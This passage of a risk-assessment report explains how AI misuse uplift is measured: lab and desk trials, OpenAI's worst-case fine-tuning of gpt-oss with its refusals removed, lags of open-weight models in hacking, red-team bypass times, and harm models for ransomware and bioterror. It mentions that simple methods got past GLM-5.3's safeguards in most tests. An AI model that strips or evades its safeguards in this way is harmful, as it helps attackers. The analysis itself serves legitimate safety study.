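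Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting dangerous information despite the models' safeguards. But that figure is the share of participants who gave no indication of difficulty. It would include anyone who met a refusal and did not mention it, so it is a weak test of the safeguards.

AI developers run their own trials before a release. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic ran trials with beginners for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon. The result contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies were often very small, with perhaps eight to ten participants. If three of ten people pass without AI and six of ten pass with it, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of pass rates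 runs from about 0.7 to 6. A graded score gives more information than a pass-or-fail result, but even then trials of this size can detect only large effects.

RAND and OpenAI published early studies of this kind in 2024. The studies tested planning and finding information rather than laboratory work, and neither found a statistically significant advantage for people who had access to AI. The models they used are now far out of date.

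### Why desk and laboratory results differ

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking what any safety test measured and which claims that measurement supports. The desk trial measured correct answers to difficult questions, and the laboratory trial measured finished practical work. The risk ratio was about 3.4 in the desk trial and perhaps 1.4 for a typical task in the laboratory trial. The gap has several possible explanations, and the two trials provide some evidence about each.

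Chance could explain part of the difference between the two estimates. With a baseline accuracy of 5%, Zhang and colleagues' interval corresponds to a risk ratio between about 2.4 and 5.3. Active Site's interval for a typical task has an upper limit of 2.62, so the two intervals barely overlap.

The choice of models explains little of the difference between the two trials' results, since both took place around the middle of 2025 and used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Active Site had turned off the classifiers, which should have led its trial to find more uplift than the other, not less.

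Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to learn a technique by watching someone do it. This suggests that practical skill was an obstacle, but an obstacle that is equally hard for everyone does not reduce the ratio. Suppose AI raises the share of people with a workable plan from 20% to 60%. If half of those people can carry it out, 10% succeed without AI and 30% with it. If only a tenth can, the figures are 2% and 6%. The ratio is 3 in both cases. Practical difficulty makes uplift smaller in percentage points and much harder to detect, but something else must have reduced the ratio.

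Wrong advice also explains the pattern across tasks better than poor manual skill does. The AI group did better at growing cells, which takes careful handwork, and slightly worse at cloning, which depends much more on analysis that a computer can do.

How the problem is presented probably matters too. In a desk-based test, an expert has already written a precise question that a beginner can paste into a chatbot, whereas in a laboratory, beginners have to work out what is wrong and describe it in words they may not know. The mid-2025 models performed badly on poorly written requests, which would have hurt the laboratory group more.

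The comparison group also had far more time in the laboratory trial, 156 hours in total, than in the desk trial, where most questions allowed at most an hour and a half. Given weeks, people can find a lot by searching. Half of the AI group had grown cells by day 31 and half of the internet group by day 45, so some of AI's advantage disappeared as the internet group caught up. In the desk trial the comparison group hardly improved with time, but those participants had hours rather than weeks. On the problem where everyone was given the key paper, AI's advantage disappeared, which is consistent with the laboratory result.

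Some people used the models badly. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. The lack of images can't explain the gap on its own, because people working at desks also did worse with the models than the models did alone. Heavier users in the laboratory didn't clearly succeed more often either, but this is hard to interpret because people who are struggling may ask more questions.

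The participants also differed. Half of Active Site's were studying a biological science, so they were probably better at searching for biological information than the arts graduates who answered many of the desk questions. Active Site found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI on growing cells, but it could have missed a moderate difference.

On this evidence, the best explanations for the smaller ratio are wrong advice, badly described problems and the extra time for searching. Practical difficulty mainly explains why so few people in either group finished. Better models could reduce wrong advice and badly described problems even if users' manual skills did not improve, so the 2025 laboratory result should not be treated as an upper limit for later models. The desk result cannot adequately replace it because it omits the practical work.

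### Experts in the laboratory

A trial can use experts as the baseline or as the users of the AI, depending on what it is meant to measure. The desk trial compared beginners who had AI with experts who didn't, which helps estimate how many more people can reach an expert's level. Estimating what AI adds for people who are already experts requires a different trial, in which some experts get AI and others don't.

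There are few laboratory results of that second kind. In advice published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, one of the researchers who ran the Active Site trial describes trials with teams of experts as substantially harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and a trial of original research needs a definition of success for work that nobody has done before. Dangerous subjects also need closer supervision.

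The trials with beginners do not show whether AI helps experts more, because experts can recognise its mistakes, or less, because they already know most of what it tells them. This gap is serious because experts can account for more of the added harm even when their uplift ratio is smaller.

### Trials and new models

Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. The AI group got access to new models from the three companies as they appeared, so the result reflects a changing mix of models rather than any one model. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. Active Site published its results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and the analysis of wrong advice followed in November. By then, the models in the trial were no longer at the frontier.

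The trial's length is a problem as well as its cost. It took a team of four more than a year. METR puts the cost at $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million it gives for LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions for testing models. METR proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year to check whether cheaper tests predict what people can do. Developers would rely on the cheaper tests between trials. This works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do once people have downloaded the weights.

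Cheaper tests can be made to resemble the work more closely. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest finding the points in a large trial where AI helped or misled people, and turning them into questions for every new model. Rodriguez and colleagues' tests of 2026 models move toward this approach. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, uses 100 routine tasks in which an AI agent has to interpret raw experimental data, because questions built around published figures may leave out the ambiguity of everyday results. Such tests can show that a model has stopped giving wrong advice, but not whether a beginner would ask for the advice or manage to follow it.

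A comparison group that doesn't use AI is also getting harder to find. Four of Active Site's 76 internet participants admitted to using AI occasionally, though leaving them out did not change the conclusions. More cheating would make AI's effect look smaller. Suppose the true success rates are 10% without AI and 20% with it. If a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses AI and gets the full benefit, that group's rate rises to 12.5% and the measured ratio falls from 2 to 1.6. Zhang and colleagues could track the use of AI on their own platform but not elsewhere. For the written questions, they paid most participants by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers, which removed one reason to cheat.

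## Comparing a model with those anyone can download

A downloadable model is an unusually stable baseline because nobody can withdraw it from circulation. A developer about to publish a new open-weight model can ask how much risk and benefit it would add to that of the models already available. A developer of a closed model can use the same baseline, but has to account for its own safeguards and for how soon open-weight models will catch up.

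### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate how dangerous others could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed the model's refusals and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They were imitating a technically skilled attacker who had at least a million dollars' worth of computing time and could improve an existing model but not build one from scratch.

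They compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

| Tests | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Clearly better on one, level or slightly better on three |
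| Four biology tests from SecureBio | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Cybersecurity | Level or worse | Not compared |

The comparison with o3 was mainly about absolute risk. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its safety policy, at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in making known biological weapons. A model weaker than o3 should therefore be below that level too. The comparison with open-weight models was about marginal risk, and it covered only biology. For cybersecurity, the case for release depended on all the models being well below the "High" level.

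Wallace and colleagues did not alter the other open-weight models in the same way, so their baseline is too low and their estimate of the marginal risk is too high. Like Fogel's deliberate exaggerations in favour of the railroads, this error strengthens a finding that the difference is small. But they acknowledge that they may not have got the most out of gpt-oss, because their training data was limited and their tools were simple. That would lower their estimate, so it is not a strict upper bound.

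The baseline also rose during the study. Two of the three open-weight models came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so DeepSeek's was the only one of the three it tested.

In their 2025 paper, Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open-weight models could do in biology, and they wrote that this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. In the version for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) wrote instead that the results led them to believe the "net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". The test scores alone cannot support this stronger claim, because two models with equal scores can do different amounts of harm if one is easier to run or retrain. The 2025 paper lists ease of running or retraining among the factors it did not measure.

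### Releases that stay released

A release is easier to justify when the model is close in capability to existing open-weight models than when it is close to a rival's closed model, which the rival may later withdraw. DeepSeek can't withdraw the copies of R1 that people already have, so whatever gpt-oss added to the open-weight models available in August 2025 could only shrink as better ones came out.

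But the argument depends on the measurement being right. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button", so a release can't be reversed if the measurement turns out to be wrong. Suppose tests suggest that a new model will add 10 frauds a year, but there is a 10% chance that the tests are wrong and it will add 200.

| Type of release | If the tests were right | If the tests were wrong | Expected frauds added in the first year |
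|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, with any mistake corrected after three months | 10 | 57.5 | about 15 |
| Open-weight | 10 | 200 | 29 |

The open-weight release is expected to add about twice as many frauds in the first year, although both models had the same test results. In the second year, the open-weight model adds another 29, unless defences or other open-weight models have improved, while the closed model adds 10. The developer of an open-weight model should therefore leave a wider margin for error than the developer of a closed one. The margin matters particularly for gpt-oss, because some of the scores were uncertain by several percentage points, about as much as the difference SecureBio found.

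Wallace and colleagues also warn about what the Frontier Model Forum calls risk creep, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI was able to partly address this in 2025 by showing that gpt-oss was weaker than a closed model it considered safe enough. Once existing open-weight models are themselves dangerous, a developer can no longer make that argument and can offer only a small marginal risk as reassurance.

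### How far open-weight models trail

For a closed model, the main question is how long its abilities will stay out of reach of people who can only use downloadable models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this for hacking in the summer of 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI tested them on 70 short tasks, each for a particular skill, and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. It then looked for earlier closed models with similar results.

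| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None: it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | over 7 months |

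AISI puts the lag at four to seven months for GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results, because it has fewer simulated networks and can't always tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

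The open-weight models were also cheaper at list prices. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An ability that becomes downloadable after five months may therefore cost much less to use, which could attract people who would not have paid for the closed model. Users could also afford more attempts, although repeated failures on a live network might alert the network's owner.

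Other measurements give lags between two and seven months. One is in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index of general ability and measures the lag on the day each model's weights came out.

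| Open-weight model | Ability | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General | about 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Hacking | about 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Hacking | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | General | 64 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | General | 175 days | Raschka |

Epoch AI puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months. These figures differ partly because of the tests and partly because of the dates used. Moonshot, for example, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and published the weights on 4 November, so using the announcement date would make its lag 53 days instead of 64. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work. Companies with closed models may also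 have had equally good private models for some time before releasing one.

AISI cautioned that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had not matched those two models when AISI and CAISI jointly tested it in July. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

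GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos Preview in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis from Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that both models could build complete attacks on software without help. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*. The lag on this skill was about five months.

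These lags are measured back from an open-weight model's release, but the developer of a closed model needs to know how long after its own model's release people will be able to download one with the same abilities. If a new leading open-weight model comes out every three months, and each is four months behind closed models on the day it appears, the wait will be between four months, which is the published lag, and seven months, with an average of five and a half.

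### Risk brought forward

If the same ability will soon be downloadable anyway, a closed release mainly brings the risk forward. The harm it adds is approximately

(monthly harm with the closed model − monthly harm without it) × months until the ability is downloadable

Suppose a closed model with its safeguards on leads to 12 extra break-ins a month. After five months, an equally capable open-weight model comes out, and because it has no effective safeguards, it leads to 30 extra break-ins a month, whether or not the closed model exists. The closed model's release therefore adds 12 × 5 = 60 break-ins. An assessor who ignored the open-weight model and counted two years of use would get 12 × 24 = 288. Delaying the closed release by two months would prevent 24 break-ins, and delaying it by five months would prevent all 60.

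If attackers keep finding new victims, starting five months earlier means five more months of break-ins, so describing the harm as "brought forward" can understate it. The total harm stays the same only if something limits the number of break-ins, such as a fixed number of vulnerable machines that attackers would eventually have reached.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an AISI estimate from February 2026 that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model with a five-month lead could reliably complete hacking tasks about twice as long.

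The result of 60 depends on several assumptions, which the table changes one at a time, except in the last row. The counts are of break-ins over two years.

| Assumption | Break-ins the closed release adds |
|---|---|
| The open-weight model arrives after five months and everyone switches | 60 |
| Without the closed release, the open-weight model would have taken eight months | 150 |
| Half of the extra break-ins come from people who would never use the open-weight model | 174 |
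| Defenders use the five months to reduce later break-ins from 30 to 25 a month | −35 |
| The same, but only defenders get the closed model | −95 |

#### Open developers may learn from the closed model

The closed model may affect when the open-weight model is released, which the formula doesn't account for. A developer can train a model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation, and can also see from a competitor's success which approaches are worth trying. If the closed release brings the open-weight model forward by three months, it also causes those three months of unprotected use. In the example, that adds 90 break-ins, which is more than the closed model causes directly, and it would add them even if the closed model had perfect safeguards.

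Fogel's estimate had a related problem, since competition from trains may have kept water shipping rates low in 1890. In both cases, the alternative an assessor observes differs from the one that would have existed without the innovation.

It is hard to measure how much open developers gain from distillation, and the effect may differ between abilities. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind at attacking software. That would make sense if closed models refuse most requests for such attacks, because a model trained on their answers would see few examples. Safeguards against misuse might then also slow the spread of dangerous skills, a benefit that a test of one model's users would not measure.

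#### Users may not switch

Some people who misuse a closed model would not switch to an open-weight one, even if it were equally good. Those who can't set it up, though, could often pay a company to run it for them. If half of the extra break-ins come from people who wouldn't switch, the closed model still adds 6 a month after the fifth month, bringing the total to 174. The harm then depends more on how long the closed model stays in use than on the lag.

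If a closed model's safeguards block most harmful requests, attackers may do better with a weaker model that has none. AISI and CAISI turned off the closed models' system-level safeguards when comparing them with Kimi K3, so their results show the difference in ability rather than in what attackers can get. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple methods that failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic was comparing its own products with a competitor's, so an independent repeat would be useful. If the result holds, some attackers will already prefer GLM-5.3 to stronger closed models, and a new closed model will add little for them when it comes out.

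#### Defenders may use the interval

AISI calls the lag a preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses before attackers have an equally good model. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. In the example, a head start that prevents 5 break-ins a month prevents 95 over the remaining 19 months, more than the 60 that the closed release adds. Restricting the model to defenders would still prevent the 95 break-ins without adding the 60.

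After a defender finds a flaw, someone still has to write the repair and users have to install it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, showed that GLM-5.3 could use published repairs to attack Firefox before its users had received them. A defender's real head start is therefore the lag minus the time it takes to deliver the repair, and it is zero for equipment that nobody updates.

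There is little evidence yet about what happens when the interval ends. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is some evidence against an immediate surge in attacks, but victims often discover attacks late and may never learn which model the attacker used. Even if there was no surge, the reason could be either that the model adds little or that defenders used their five months well.

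#### Hacking and biology may have different lags

A model's lag in general ability can be a poor guide to its lag in a particular dangerous ability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. That model was only 64 days behind in general ability, but it may be much further behind in hacking, at least until someone retrains it. GLM-5.2, by contrast, lagged less in hacking than in general ability.

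There is less evidence for biology, and it is less direct than AISI's measurements for hacking, but two results suggest a lag of months rather than years. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading closed models on both hacking and biology tasks, and refused none of them. The altered gpt-oss about equalled o3 on SecureBio's biology tests four months after o3's release, but remained behind it on several hacking tests.

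Even if the lag were the same in both fields, it would help defenders less in biology than in software. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but developing a vaccine or stockpiling protective equipment usually takes much longer than five months. Attackers are also slower in biology, because they still have to do laboratory work after getting advice. A closed release that lets an attacker start a biological project five months early may therefore cause no visible harm in those months, and an assessor who counted only the harm in that period would miss any harm that came later.

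## Converting uplift into expected harm

If a model multiplies people's chance of completing a harmful task by 2.4, the harm to society could rise by much more than that or hardly at all. A trial measures how well people do once they have started. It doesn't measure how many would start, or how much damage they would do. The expected harm in a year is

expected harm = N × p × H

where N now counts attempts rather than people, and p and H are again the chance of success and the average damage from a success. All three can differ between the world with the model (1) and the baseline (0), so

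marginal risk = N₁p₁H₁ − N₀p₀H₀

A trial estimates p₁ and p₀, and only for the people and the task it studied. An assessor has to find the other four numbers elsewhere.

### Attempts that would not otherwise have happened

Suppose for now that each success does the same damage with or without the model. The change in the number of successes is then

N₁p₁ − N₀p₀ = N₁(p₁ − p₀) + p₀(N₁ − N₀)

The first term corresponds to Fogel's social saving, because it multiplies the improvement per attempt by the number of attempts with the innovation. A social saving leaves out the second term. (This comparison is an original derivation, not a published result.)

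In the invented example with internet search as the baseline, the success rate rose from 1.0% to 2.4%. Suppose the model also raises the number of attempts from 10 to 20 a year.

| Assumption about attempts | Calculation | Extra successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 | 10 × 1.4% | 0.14 |
| Fixed at 20 | 20 × 1.4% | 0.28 |
| Rising from 10 to 20 | 20 × 2.4% − 10 × 1.0% | 0.38 |

The trial's ratio is 2.4, but expected successes go from 0.10 to 0.48 a year, a factor of 4.8.

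Holding the quantity fixed overstates a benefit because people who buy only because the price fell gain little. People who turn to crime only because a model makes it easier may also gain little, but their victims lose as much as other criminals' victims. The expected harm from each new attempt should therefore be calculated with the full success rate of 2.4%, not just the improvement of 1.4 percentage points.

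New attempts do not always add to the total harm. If the ten newcomers gave up another crime to try this one, an assessor should subtract the harm the other crime would have caused. If the model draws criminals away from this crime, N₁ is smaller than N₀ and the second term is negative.

Economists would use an elasticity to describe how the number of attempts responds to the success rate, as they do for demand and price. If a 1% rise in the success rate raises the number of attempts by ε%, harm grows by a factor of (p₁/p₀)^(1+ε). Doubling the attempts in the example corresponds to an ε of about 0.8. If ε were 2, harm would rise almost fourteenfold. The published methods either rely on a guess about this response or treat the number of attempts as fixed.

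### From a trial result to expected deaths

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) converts a hypothetical trial result into expected deaths from an epidemic that one person or a very small group starts deliberately. In the trial, AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps people write plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory. Righetti estimates the effect for three groups.

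| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make the virus, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share able to make the virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try in a given year, without AI | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try in a given year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

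After allowing for people who fail or get caught, Righetti gives an attack a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, which would kill about 2.5 million people. The annual probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected annual deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion. These totals come from a simulation that uses a wide range for each input, so they do not equal the product of the central values.

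This calculation allows for new attempts by assuming that the willingness to try doubles in the two larger groups. Without that doubling, the final probability would be a little over half as large. The doubling is a judgement, and no trial could measure it.

Righetti's 90% range for annual deaths is 146 to 35,000 without AI and 1,200 to 305,000 with it. Both totals depend on the same unknowns, such as how many people want to start an epidemic and how many it would kill, so if one total is high the other probably is too. The sevenfold increase is therefore less uncertain than either total, and the overlap between the ranges does not mean that AI might easily make no difference. But a government deciding how much to spend on prevention needs to know whether the total with AI is closer to 1,200 or 305,000.

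Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the calculation and gave their own numbers. Their median estimate of expected deaths also started at 2,000 but rose only to 8,000. The agreement is close for such a subject, although they had seen Righetti's estimates before giving their own.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Cybercrime is common enough that researchers can base more of the calculation on data from past incidents. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step procedure.

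1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method. Their categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so they keep a few that are plausible, have precedents and could benefit from AI.
2. Divide each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. The first two multiply to give N. The chance of success is itself a chain of steps, and the attacker has to complete all of them.
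3. Estimate every factor for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose an indicator of AI ability for each factor, usually a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks.
5. Ask experts what value the factor would take if attackers had an AI that could do a particular benchmark task but nothing harder. The experts give a best guess and a range, discuss their reasons and then revise their answers.
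6. Draw a value for each factor from one expert's ranges, multiply them, and repeat this many thousands of times to get a range for the total.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the procedure to nine scenarios. In one of them, criminals break into a small firm through its website, copy its data, encrypt its computers and demand a ransom. The baseline has ten criminal groups, each making 200 attacks a year. Nine uncertain steps, with chances of success between 50% and 90%, multiply to 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, since only about 30% of victims pay. The expected harm is

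10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Murray and colleagues compared this with known ransom payments. If every criminal in the business earned as much as these do, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, compared with the $813 million recorded for 2024. This is a useful check on the number of successful attacks and the size of the ransoms, but not on the recovery cost, which makes up most of the damage.

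They then estimate three kinds of uplift. *Efficacy uplift*, which a trial also measures, is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. *Volume uplift* is the number of attacks with AI divided by the number without it. In the invented example these are 2.4 and 2, which multiply to give the factor of 4.8. *Target uplift* means that attackers can go after larger or better-defended victims. It has no formula, so Murray and colleagues look for it by comparing similar attacks on small and large targets.

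With the best AI of October 2025, the estimated harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for amateurs who use email to trick firms into paying false invoices. None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase in every scenario. Evidence of target uplift was weak. For ransomware, the growth in attackers was mainly among those targeting small firms. For attacks on infrastructure, the number of attackers grew more among those targeting large facilities, but successful attacks still increased more against small ones.

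Estimated harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by governments and ransomware against large firms. One reason was a judgement that AI tools would sometimes mislead attackers who were already skilled. The fall was also partly an artefact of how the estimators expressed their uncertainty. The estimates with AI had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed some very high values and lowered the average.

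Murray and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates for these two scenarios and six others by answering in the roles of five different experts. Human experts assessed only the ransomware attacks on small firms, and nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. When the researchers compared the two methods on that scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers, which an uplift trial doesn't measure, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large.

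Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They also compare a pre-AI baseline with a world in which every attacker has full use of an AI with no working safeguards, so their results estimate what AI as a whole could add rather than what one more release would add.

### Time as the price of an attack

A developer that relies on safeguards needs to know p₁ for people who have to get past them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) estimates it from the time an attack would take. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. This one considers an imaginary AI assistant and novices with less than $30,000 to spend.

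Experts first estimate how a novice's chance of success grows with the time spent, if there is no assistant. They also estimate how much time different novices would be willing to spend, which works like a demand curve. Using tests of the assistant's abilities, they draw a second success curve for the assistant without safeguards. The developer then pays a *red team*, people who try to get past the safeguards, and records how long they take to get answers to a set of harmful requests. Adding this time to the second curve gives a third one, for the assistant with its safeguards on. For each curve, the expected harm is

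N × H × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how many novices would spend that long. The uplift is the harm on the third curve minus the harm on the first. (The published formula for the case with no assistant contains the second curve instead of the first, apparently a misprint.)

The following invented figures average to 1.0% and 2.4%, as before. The safeguards double the time it takes to get useful help, so someone who spends three months gets only as far as they would have in six weeks without them.

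| Time the novice will spend | Share of novices | Success with no assistant | Success, safeguards off | Success, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 3 months | 30% | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 7% | 12% | 7% |
| Average | | 1.0% | 2.4% | 1.12% |

Anyone patient enough can get past the safeguards, but most novices give up first, so the safeguards cut the uplift from 1.4 percentage points to 0.12.

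Clymer and colleagues assume that the number of attempts is fixed, and they count only people who spend more than two weeks trying. A full demand curve would include people who don't try now because it would take them a year, but who would try if it took two months. The researchers acknowledge that some assumptions are false and say that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk. Choosing a generous number of attempts isn't enough to make this assumption conservative. In the earlier example, using 20 attempts both with and without the model gives 0.28 extra successes instead of 0.38, because it also inflates the baseline that the developer subtracts. It is simpler to use separate numbers of attempts with and without the model, since reaching 0.38 with a single number would require 27 attempts, more than anyone expects in either case.

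The risk after release also depends on how quickly the developer responds to problems. Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens if somebody publishes a method that defeats all the safeguards at once. Novices still need months to complete an attack, so in their simulation the risk takes three months to reach the developer's limit. A developer that can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month stays below that limit. A one-month response would be too slow for an attack that takes only days.

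### How far the success rate without AI moves the result

Even a well-run trial may give a poor estimate of p₀. Five of the 76 people in Active Site's internet group completed the core laboratory tasks, which is consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 15%. The rate for real attackers could lie outside that range, since they have different skills and more to do. Experts cited by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also say that variable data and the role of tacit knowledge make it hard to set a credible baseline in biology.

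The effect of an error in p₀ depends on which of the trial's results an assessor carries over to the real world. The table shows this for the invented example, again with attempts rising from 10 to 20.

| True success rate without AI | Extra successes if the ratio of 2.4 holds | Extra successes if the difference of 1.4 points holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 1.0% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 5.0% | 1.90 | 0.78 |

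If the ratio holds, the marginal risk is proportional to p₀, so a 25-fold range in p₀ makes it vary 25-fold. If the difference holds, the marginal risk varies only 2.6-fold, entirely because of the new attempts.

The reason p₀ is wrong suggests which column to use. Suppose the trial covered only part of the attack, and one attacker in five succeeds at the rest, with or without AI. Both success rates then fall by the same proportion, to 0.2% and 0.48%, so the ratio stays the same. If p₀ is higher because real attackers are more skilled than the volunteers, the ratio will probably be smaller, since skilled people have less to gain. The difference may then be safer to carry over, but a trial with more skilled volunteers would be better than either.

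An assessor should not multiply an uplift ratio by just any published total for existing harm. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* reports that estimates of current damage vary widely, so the dollar value of a 10% increase in cybercrime is proportionally as uncertain as the total it applies to.

### Steps that AI does not ease

If AI guaranteed success at the first three uncertain steps of the ransomware scenario (getting in, running code and gaining administrator privileges), the attack's chance of success would rise from 6.4% to 30%, a factor of 4.8. Better AI help with those steps could not raise it further. The attackers would still have to find the data, spread through the network, copy files out and destroy the backups. Murray and colleagues see little room for AI to help with some of these steps.

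The experts were not asked about steps that already succeed in at least 85% of attempts, to save them time. Making any one of these steps certain would raise the overall chance of success by at most 18%. But the ransomware scenario has four of them, and their effects multiply. Making all four certain would raise the overall chance by 71%, so leaving them out is risky.

The main obstacle to the largest attacks may be operational rather than technical. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers an attack that does $100 billion of damage. Such an attack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week, some ten thousand times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The paper finds no single narrow technical bottleneck and identifies the attackers' operational capacity as the main constraint. A trial in which AI helps people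 write attack software faster would therefore be of little use in estimating how much likelier such a blackout has become.

AI can also improve the odds of completing several steps together by more than tests of each step suggest. Suppose an attack has two steps, each with a 10% chance of success, so 1% of attempts succeed. If AI raises the chance of success at one step to 50%, the overall chance is 5%, a gain of 4 percentage points. If it does so at both steps, the overall chance is 25%, a gain of 24 points. An assessor who tested the two steps separately and added the gains would expect a gain of only 8 points.

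The number of attackers and their chance of success are also connected, because a higher chance should attract more attackers. Murray and colleagues ask their experts how many attackers there would be at each level of AI ability, but acknowledge that they don't model this link. Suppose there could be 10 or 30 attempts and the success rate could be 1.0% or 3.8%, with each value equally likely. If the two are independent, the expected number of successes is 20 × 2.4% = 0.48. If the higher success rate always occurs with 30 attempts, it is 0.62.

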